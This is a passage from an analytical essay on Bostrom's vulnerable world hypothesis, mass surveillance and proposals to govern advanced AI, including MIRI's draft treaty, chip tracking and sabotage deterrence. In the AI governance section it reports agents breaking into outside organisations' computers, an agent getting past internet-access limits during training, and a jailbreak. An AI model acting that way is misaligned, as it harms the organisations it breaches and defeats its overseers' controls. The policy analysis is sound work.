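Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development is unrealistic, because it would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers *differential technological development*, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because it might allow a smaller plant to make bomb material, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that. Even a month's delay could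 matter if it gave people time to prepare a defence, but delay is not a lasting solution if attack remains easier than defence.

Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. Suppose there are 10,000 would-be destroyers, and the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the 10,000 to 5,000 prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between those two figures, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent.

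Greater altruism would do little for type 2b either. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it a small part of their income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2 per cent to tempt them, this would avert disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent. Changing motives would do more to prevent a first strike, because only a few governments have to change. Finland and Sweden, for example, would not attack each other even if one could do so safely.

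Deterrence fails against the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if they were certain to be caught. Secrecy fails when others can repeat the discovery. Controlling materials works for uranium, but it would not have worked if nuclear weapons could be made from something as common as glass.

These arguments show that no single measure would be enough against every possible black ball, but they leave open whether a combination would work against the dangers people can already foresee. Bostrom recommends starting with limited steps such as background checks in certain laboratories, tracking of key equipment, protection for whistleblowers and better air filters. He warns that these steps would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

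### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what extremely effective policing might look like, Bostrom describes a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones continuously send encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most rooms and cars.

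The system's software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. AI and people watch the officers for abuse. In a note, Bostrom suggests sending an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten think it worth investigating. He says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of possible uses.

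He says that if the cost fell to around $140 a person per year, the whole world could be under continuous watch for less than 1 per cent of its economic output, though he does not say that anyone could build this so cheaply now. Whether the share is below 1 per cent depends on whether one measures output at market exchange rates, which count what it would fetch in dollars, or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

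| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 7.7 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Cost at $140 each | $1.08 trillion | $1.15 trillion |
| Share of output at market exchange rates | 1.2% of $88 trillion | 1.0% of $117 trillion |
| Share of output at purchasing power parity | 0.8% of $135 trillion | 0.6% of $205 trillion |

When the paper appeared, the claim was right at purchasing power parity and slightly wrong at market exchange rates. By 2025 it was about right on both, although part of the change is inflation, which would probably raise the cost of the system too. Market rates seem more suitable for cameras and computer chips, which cost much the same everywhere, and purchasing power parity for officers' wages. Either way, the system would cost less than half of what the world spends on its armed forces. Poor countries would find it harder to afford. Where output per person is $700 a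 year, $140 per person is a fifth of it, so richer countries would have to pay if they wanted the system to cover everyone.

Bostrom also thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, but that assumes it works as intended. Accuracy is a more serious problem than cost because plotters are so rare. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, a population of 8 billion includes 8,000 of them. Suppose a detector catches every one but also makes some mistakes about everybody else:

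| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number flagged | For each plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |

If one person in a million is a plotter, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people will flag about a thousand of them for every plotter. Bostrom predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To reach that ratio, the detector could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000. He also mentions a policy of imprisoning anyone who, based on unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting an attack on that scale. Among people just over that threshold, about 99 innocent people would be imprisoned for each plotter.

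The ratio matters less if a flag leads only to a closer look. Suppose the detector wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of people, or about 800,000, every day. If an officer spent ten minutes on each case, the world would need only about 17,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. But if the authorities imprisoned people on a flag alone, they would lock up more than 290 million innocent people in a year, assuming the errors fell on different people each day.

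The plotters it misses would be a worse problem. A detector that caught 99 per cent of the 8,000 plotters would leave 80 free. If each of those 80 destroyed a city of a million people, the 80 million deaths would be horrific, but they would amount to about 1 per cent of humanity, far below Bostrom's threshold. The best argument for mass surveillance is the danger that any one plotter could release a pathogen that killed billions, but surveillance would be least reliable against that danger because it would have to stop every plotter. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000, the system could miss only about one plotter in 800,000.

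Some plotters would lack the skill or patience to act, which makes the task easier. But new plotters would keep appearing, and those who knew how the system worked would try to fool it.

### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says that the ability of surveillance and global governance to protect against black balls is a considerable reason in their favour, roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. But he adds that other reasons might outweigh it, and he does not claim that they would be good on balance.

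Some readers have nevertheless taken the paper as a plan, and the investor Peter Thiel has attacked it as a case for world government. They misread Bostrom, but the mistake is understandable. The summary for policymakers at the top of the paper mentions worldwide real-time surveillance, and a reader could miss that such surveillance is necessary only for a "general capacity" to deal with certain inventions. Bostrom also says almost nothing about the downsides of the two remedies when he presents them, because he considers those downsides well known, and he discusses the downsides only later.

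He concedes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower could stabilise the world if it became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The power to do this would not have to come from a treaty or an elected body, and it would not have to be used only by legitimate means. He is describing what would be enough to prevent devastation, not what he would like. But this means that the argument for global enforcement does not by itself favour an accountable enforcer over an unaccountable one.

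Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build mass surveillance and global enforcement once a black ball was in sight. People knew about the danger of nuclear war during the Cold War, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. States need time to negotiate, and one can hold out for years while another may change its mind. A surveillance system would also take years to build. The warning might come only days or hours before the first attack, for instance if a blogger explained how anyone could misuse a new laboratory result.

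He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He concedes that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government would only have to switch the system on. He quotes a 2013 warning from Sanchez that cameras the police could switch on only with a warrant might work properly for years and still be hard to dismantle when someone worse took over. One possible safeguard is to require several independent parties to agree before the system can run.

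Bostrom suggests that building a surveillance system carefully in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism, by making a cruder system unnecessary in a crisis. This is possible, but a government that wanted the power for bad reasons could make the same argument. The argument works only if the early system would be easier to control than the cruder one, and its builders could not guarantee that this would remain true under their successors.

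### Evidence that individuals are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson replied to the paper in 2018, before its formal publication. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has seen no data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than one could 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who looked at an index of weapon lethality. Sandberg found that the deadliest weapons had become far deadlier up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large teams.

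This is a good objection to the claim that the world is already growing steadily more vulnerable. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, because a black ball might arrive without a trend leading up to it. In Bostrom's counterfactual, the harm that individuals could do would not have risen until someone connected the battery. Still, without a rising trend, there is less reason to think that a black ball is near, and so less reason to accept the dangers of preparing for one now. Those observations are also at least eight years old, so the trend would be worth measuring again.

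Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. For every unlikely disaster that more governance would prevent, someone can describe one that it would cause, and nobody knows how to weigh the two. He thinks researchers should look as hard for new dangers of governance as Bostrom does for new benefits, and should try to improve governance before strengthening it.

### A collapse that nobody plotted

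*The fragile world hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) argues that a certain kind of complexity can make a civilisation fragile, that this fragility can be a source of catastrophic risk, and that it may be inevitable. In the version given in the forum entry *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, if technology keeps developing, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse eventually becomes almost certain.

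Suppose hospitals stop storing medicines because daily deliveries are cheaper, the delivery companies depend on one computer network, and the network depends on a single power grid. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but a power failure can then shut down the network, stop deliveries and leave hospitals without medicines. Making everyone wear a camera would not help, because nobody is doing anything suspicious. A worldwide surveillance system might make the problem worse if other services came to depend on it.

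Manheim treats a fragile world as a kind of vulnerable world, which gives Bostrom a fairly good defense of at least the part of his remedy that concerns states. If each hospital and company saves money by adding slightly to a danger that everyone shares, the situation resembles Bostrom's example of worse global warming, and governments could agree to require spare capacity. But they would have to know where the weak points were, and they might not find out until something failed.

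### Mapping technologies and radicalising people

The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2025), objects that Bostrom treats invention as too random. In his analogy, a motorist whose car has broken down sees thousands of mysterious parts, while a mechanic knows roughly how they connect and which ones usually fail. Ćirković wants researchers to map technology in the same way, including inventions that seem possible but do not exist yet, so that people could identify the catastrophic ones, which Bostrom calls "black balls", and avoid inventing them. He points to existing forecasting methods that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and mathematical models.

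Bostrom already allows for some of this by suggesting that balls might have different textures, which would give a clue to their colour before anyone drew them. A map would make differential technological development much easier. But, as Szilard would have recognised, a map accurate enough to show which research to avoid could also show a plotter where to look. It might therefore have to be secret, and then most scientists could not use it. It would also be least likely to show the mistakes behind type 0 disasters, since those come from risks that experts have overlooked.

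Ćirković's second objection is that the number of people in the apocalyptic residual is not fixed, because experience can turn people into would-be destroyers. His example is Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual. If he is right, heavier surveillance could create more of the people it was meant to catch, which would seem to justify even heavier surveillance.

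A novel is not evidence of how often this happens. Even if it is common, the logarithmic argument that made Bostrom doubtful about changing motives also suggests that the harm would be limited. If halving the residual would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should not raise the risk by much more than that. The danger would be greater if surveillance radicalised people with unusual access, such as the biologists and engineers under the closest watch, because a few hundred of them could pose a greater threat than thousands of angry people with no training.

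Ćirković accepts that something like the panopticon might be necessary if people are unlucky enough, and he says that some critics have misunderstood Bostrom on this point. But he wants people to try the map and deradicalisation first.

### Faster invention and the motives of the enforcer

A more optimistic response is to invent faster. A dangerous technology stops being a black ball once a cheap enough defence against it exists, such as a vaccine that works against any engineered virus. If the defence normally arrives ten years after the weapon, doubling the pace of all research would shorten the dangerous period to five years. People in open societies also pursue many ideas at once, so one of them might find the defence before anybody invented the weapon.

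Faster research would help if discovery were the slow part of defence. But an attacker may need only one working device, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people, and factories would not be built or nurses trained at the same faster rate. Doubling the pace of research would also bring new weapons sooner. If the risk of attack were high in the first month after a weapon's discovery, waiting five years for a defence would be little better than waiting ten. Showing that a vaccine or mask would stop a particular pathogen does not refute Bostrom either, because that pathogen would not be a black ball in his sense.

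Defenders of open societies argue more convincingly that a government strong enough to stop every dangerous project might not use its strength for that. Many governments subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming, although they have the power to stop, because the people who gain are well organised. A world government would also have a reason to suppress harmless inventions that might weaken its power and to develop weapons that might strengthen it. It could then raise the risk of catastrophe, which would count against it even for someone who cared only about survival.

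Bostrom acknowledges that either of his remedies might make the world more vulnerable, and that governments could pass his threshold for devastation by killing their own people. A ruler who tried that today would usually face revolt and economic collapse. AI police that could put down any resistance and robots that could replace workers would weaken both restraints. But he adds that such a ruler would often have less reason to kill, because the police could keep order without killing and automation would produce enough for everyone to live well.

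## Can advanced AI be limited by pledges, or would it take enforcement?

Most of Bostrom's examples are imaginary, but advanced AI exists, and some of the people building it say it could end in disaster. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thinks it would go ahead without him. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, cite all three in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think the companies are stuck in a collective action problem.

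They mainly fear a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, because it might pursue aims its makers never intended and nobody could then stop it. Other researchers are less worried. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, and the rest gave a lower one.

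### Pledges and pauses

Developers *train* an AI model by running a computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Running the finished model (*inference*) takes far less computing for each task. People who talk about pausing AI usually mean pausing the training of more powerful models.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop developing such models if its safeguards fell behind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was understandable, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful one win. But the commitment no longer applies in a close race, which is when the race model predicts the most corner-cutting.

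Companies did pause later that year, after accidents. In July, OpenAI was testing *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when some of them broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

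On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

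The companies gave something up by pausing, so these pauses are better evidence of good faith than a promise would be. But they all followed an accident small enough to survive. Outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their findings, but the companies themselves decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume. A short pause also risks little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up, so an American company could stop for two weeks without losing its lead to China.

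In July, employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

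Placing an evaluator inside a company could move its pledge from level 2 of the enforcement scale towards level 3, because someone else would know whether the company was keeping it. This is also the part of Amodei's plan that a company can carry out alone. Slowing down is harder to do alone, because each company wants to know that the others will slow down too, and one large developer had already said it saw no need to.

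### An accord without a referee

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the company signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

Under the accord, each company agreed to monitor what its models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring works, and a board committee would receive the reports and make sure problems were fixed. The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord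 Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

None of this limits how powerful a model a company may train, or how soon. A company that ignored its auditor would break a promise but not a law, and the accord doesn't cover developers in other countries. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

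If the accord's auditors turn out to be independent and publish what they find, it would still give each company some of the assurance about its rivals that a slowdown would need. On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. He had ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so in American government documents the term may now mean any AI, including systems far weaker than the ones MIRI fears.

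The United States and China have agreed on even less. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel doesn't restrict either country's AI training, but it might still help, since communication was the best predictor of whether penalties helped in the laboratory experiments.

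### An order that took effect the same day

The American government had shown on 12 June that it could give AI companies orders, not only requests. It ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

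The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way round a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration and replied that the technique exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed the order, but *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports its complaint that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

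No pledge has worked that quickly. A government already has, within its own borders, the power that level 6 of the enforcement scale describes for the whole world, and a company with hundreds of millions of users complied within hours. The case is less reassuring about accountability, because Anthropic had to comply before it had seen a full explanation. If its account is right, the order also singled out one company for a weakness that its competitors shared.

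The order also controlled access to two finished models but not the development of new ones, and Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. And an American official can't impose the same order on a developer in Beijing.

### The agreement MIRI proposes

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, potentially for decades, until people know how to build it safely. They admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist and suggest approaching it in stages.

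The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The treaty limits training by the number of calculations used, measured in *FLOPs*. A FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and a large training run takes more than 10²⁴ of them (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).

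| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing models but not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the number of calculations used in training instead, with a safety margin.

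To enforce those limits, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware at a site declared to the technical body. Countries would have 120 days to find and register such clusters. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small company or a rich hobbyist could break the ban only very slowly.

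New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the only machines that can print them. The technical body would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy either the chips or the machines. Chips would have the role that uranium had in the 1946 plan.

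At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun work that the owner had declared. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Limiting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take only 10²² a little over four years later, and anyone could train it without approval. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or reduces the computing needed to train it. The ban would cover teaching, funding and publishing as well as experiments, though work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

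Officials would interview researchers who had worked on the forbidden subjects, keep track of their jobs, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

If a country broke the rules or built a forbidden system outside the treaty, the members would normally try diplomacy and sanctions first. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. The Executive Council would review each action. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters, and the members could still attack it if it resumed the work.

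| Part of the agreement | Enforcement level | Whom it watches |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of training runs | 5 | AI developers |
| Registration of chip clusters | 3 | Owners of data centres |
| Tracking of new chips | 5 | A few manufacturers and their customers |
| Limits on research | 3, with punishment under national law | Thousands of researchers |
| Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes | 4 | Any country, inside or outside |

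Monitoring under the treaty would mostly cover companies and buildings, so ordinary people would notice it far less than Bostrom's freedom tags, though researchers would notice it a great deal.

The level also depends on who is resisting. For a small country, an alliance of the United States and China would be practically the same as a world authority with superior force. The small country could join, obey and send recommendations, but the council could reject them and amend the treaty without its consent. The United States and China would have nothing stronger than level 4 to use against each other.

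Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, but both council members, China and the United States, would have to agree to it. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The MIRI draft probably grants this protective veto, which Baruch refused to allow the great powers in 1946, because neither country would join otherwise. Each would also run its own intelligence operation and receive everything the technical body learned, so a blocked inspection would at least be a warning.

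### Would the agreement or the race be more authoritarian?

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". A government could misuse its centralised computing, its monitoring of training and its records on researchers. They would reduce the danger by defining the agreement's powers narrowly, making them transparent and sharing them among several countries.

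But they think the present course carries more of this risk. They expect that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in existence, with little public oversight, and might then hold power permanently.

This reply has some merit, because nobody elected the heads of AI companies and no treaty restrains them. But Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey, and a machine that nobody controls cannot make its owners dictators. Their comparison therefore applies only if the companies solve a problem that MIRI thinks they will fail to solve. They also compare the treaty with an unrestrained race. A country could instead make its AI companies answer to courts and elected legislators without joining a global ban, and that might carry less risk of tyranny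 than either.

### Where enforcement breaks down

An inspector can only visit a site that somebody knows about, so enforcing an AI treaty requires finding hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into preventing misuse of the chips under control, bringing new chips under control, and finding existing chips that are outside it. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the kind of chip that most AI companies use.) The paper compares eight proposals, including two by Scher, and concludes that enforcement is likely to fail first at finding hidden chips.

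How hard it is to detect a secret data centre depends on how many chips a dangerous system needs. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and gives off as much heat, so it needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. Satellites can pick it out fairly reliably. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 has no distinctive exterior. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

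There are also far more small sites to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Sales records help only partly. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

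*Is a pause enforceable?* (Otto and Koopmanschap, 2026) concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100s. Deliberate hiding might raise that threshold, while intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. This estimate rests on a single analysis of public information, and the paper doesn't cover politics or what governments would do after catching a violator.

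The breakdown point is especially awkward for MIRI's treaty because the treaty's training limit is so low. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* all set higher limits. The times below assume that the chips run at the speed Scher and colleagues use in their calculations.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Time to reach the limit with 10,000 H100s | With 1,000 H100s |
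|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours | 12 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 days | 4 months |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 years | 32 years |

A site too small for satellites to notice would need decades to exceed a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but less than two weeks to exceed the limit in MIRI's treaty, which is a thousand times lower. Enforcing MIRI's treaty would therefore depend much more on sales records, informers and the tracking of new chips. The higher limit is easier to enforce, but nobody knows whether it is low enough to prevent the training of a superintelligence.

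Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters below 100 could be quite hard to find. They also expect that continued research would lower computing requirements until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their proposed ban on research is meant to restrict the freedom of some thousands of specialists so that governments never have a reason to inspect everyone's computer.

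Compliance with the ban would be hard to verify. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but they might miss a few researchers with ordinary hardware, according to the draft treaty's notes. If such a group found a much cheaper training method, the treaty could fail with very little warning. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a precedent. They say it saved about two years of ordinary progress in one step.

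### Checking chips without reading their secrets

Engineers are making progress on monitoring data centres that inspectors already know about. Training and inference draw electricity in different patterns, so inspectors might be able to tell them apart with a meter, without seeing the model or its data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on simulated data centres. When operators did not try to hide their training, the method detected at least 96 per cent of runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

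For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current a chip drew over 23.4 hours of idling, training and answering requests. A monitor trained only on current from permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of forbidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need some way to compare chips before sending anyone to look.

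Coe and Vaynman found that arms control fails when inspections reveal too much. An electricity meter reveals very little, so a company could prove that it wasn't training a new model and still keep the workings of its existing one from a foreign inspector. Both methods would make an agreement between the United States and China easier to accept. But they need access to the site, so they wouldn't help either country find a data centre that the other had not declared.

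### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states might restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain permanent dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, for example with cyberattacks, and if that failed, perhaps by bombing the data centres. Each government would know this and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because data centres are large and easy to damage.

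The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but while a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Countries therefore have to notice the project in time and agree on what counts as going too far. Companies improve their models gradually, and no single step plainly crosses a line in the way a missile launch does.

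Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values dominance at 100 and the project costs it 20. It will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. It can lower that chance by spreading out its data centres, burying them or working in secret, but these steps would also make later inspection harder, as it became in Iran after the 2025 bombing. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the kind of war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

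Deterrence appeals to people worried about tyranny mainly because it needs no world authority. But a country that could not sabotage the great powers would have no say over what they built, and it could not appeal if one of them decided to destroy that country's data centre. MIRI's treaty would permit much the same attacks, but it would require countries to explain them publicly and forbid using them to seize territory or change a government. It would also require a review afterwards, though by the two countries most likely to have carried out the attacks.

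### Three objections to a ban

Supporters of a ban often point to nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have. Advanced chips come from fewer places than uranium does, which helps their case, but AI looks harder to control in other respects. There was almost no civilian nuclear industry to control in 1946, while businesses around the world already use millions of AI chips. Trained models are also computer files, which people can copy, unlike uranium. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the makers of many of them have published the files.

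Much of the success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons came from American pressure on allies that depended on American protection. Nobody has that kind of leverage over the United States or China. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China claims Taiwan as its territory, so the two powers might fight over the place where chip supply is easiest to control. China is also developing its own chip industry, which would further weaken control over the supply. Even matching the nuclear record would not be enough, because in MIRI's view a single violator like North Korea could be fatal.

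Other critics think a ban is unnecessary or would do harm. Scher and colleagues themselves list some of the drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might leak secrets. Better AI might also help defenders find software flaws before attackers do, or help researchers solve the alignment problem. If Anthropic's description of the June 2026 order is fair, the order suggests another drawback, which is that an authority that can stop a dangerous model can also stop one that is no more dangerous than its rivals.

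MIRI's researchers answer that defences may arrive too late, and that at least one new technology will probably favour the attacker. They call it an irresponsible gamble to let AI solve the alignment problem, because an AI capable of solving it might already be dangerous. These answers are persuasive to people who already think the danger is high. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues mention a public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that supports prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. But the governments that would have to impose the ban have not been persuaded, and the White House has chosen self-policing.

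That leaves partial coordination, which governments and companies have begun. They could place evaluators in the leading companies, require reports of accidents, and put electricity meters in large American and Chinese data centres. These measures would reach only level 2 or 3 and would not stop a determined government, but they could address much of the immediate danger because a few companies in two countries do most of the advanced AI work. Olson expected small groups to cooperate more easily than large ones, and this group is far smaller than the 200 states that would have to refrain from making mirror bacteria.

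Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A partial agreement would therefore mostly provide time, some of which the two governments could use to test inspections and negotiate something stronger. But if research continued as before, the computing needed for a given model would fall by two-thirds each year. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, a treaty that took effect in 2030 would then have to detect training runs about 80 times smaller than a 2026 treaty would.

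## Would a world authority become a tyranny?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described life without government as a war of everyone against everyone. Nobody is safe, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others, and people have little reason to plant crops that someone else may take. Hobbes concluded that people should submit to a sovereign strong enough to frighten them all into keeping the peace.

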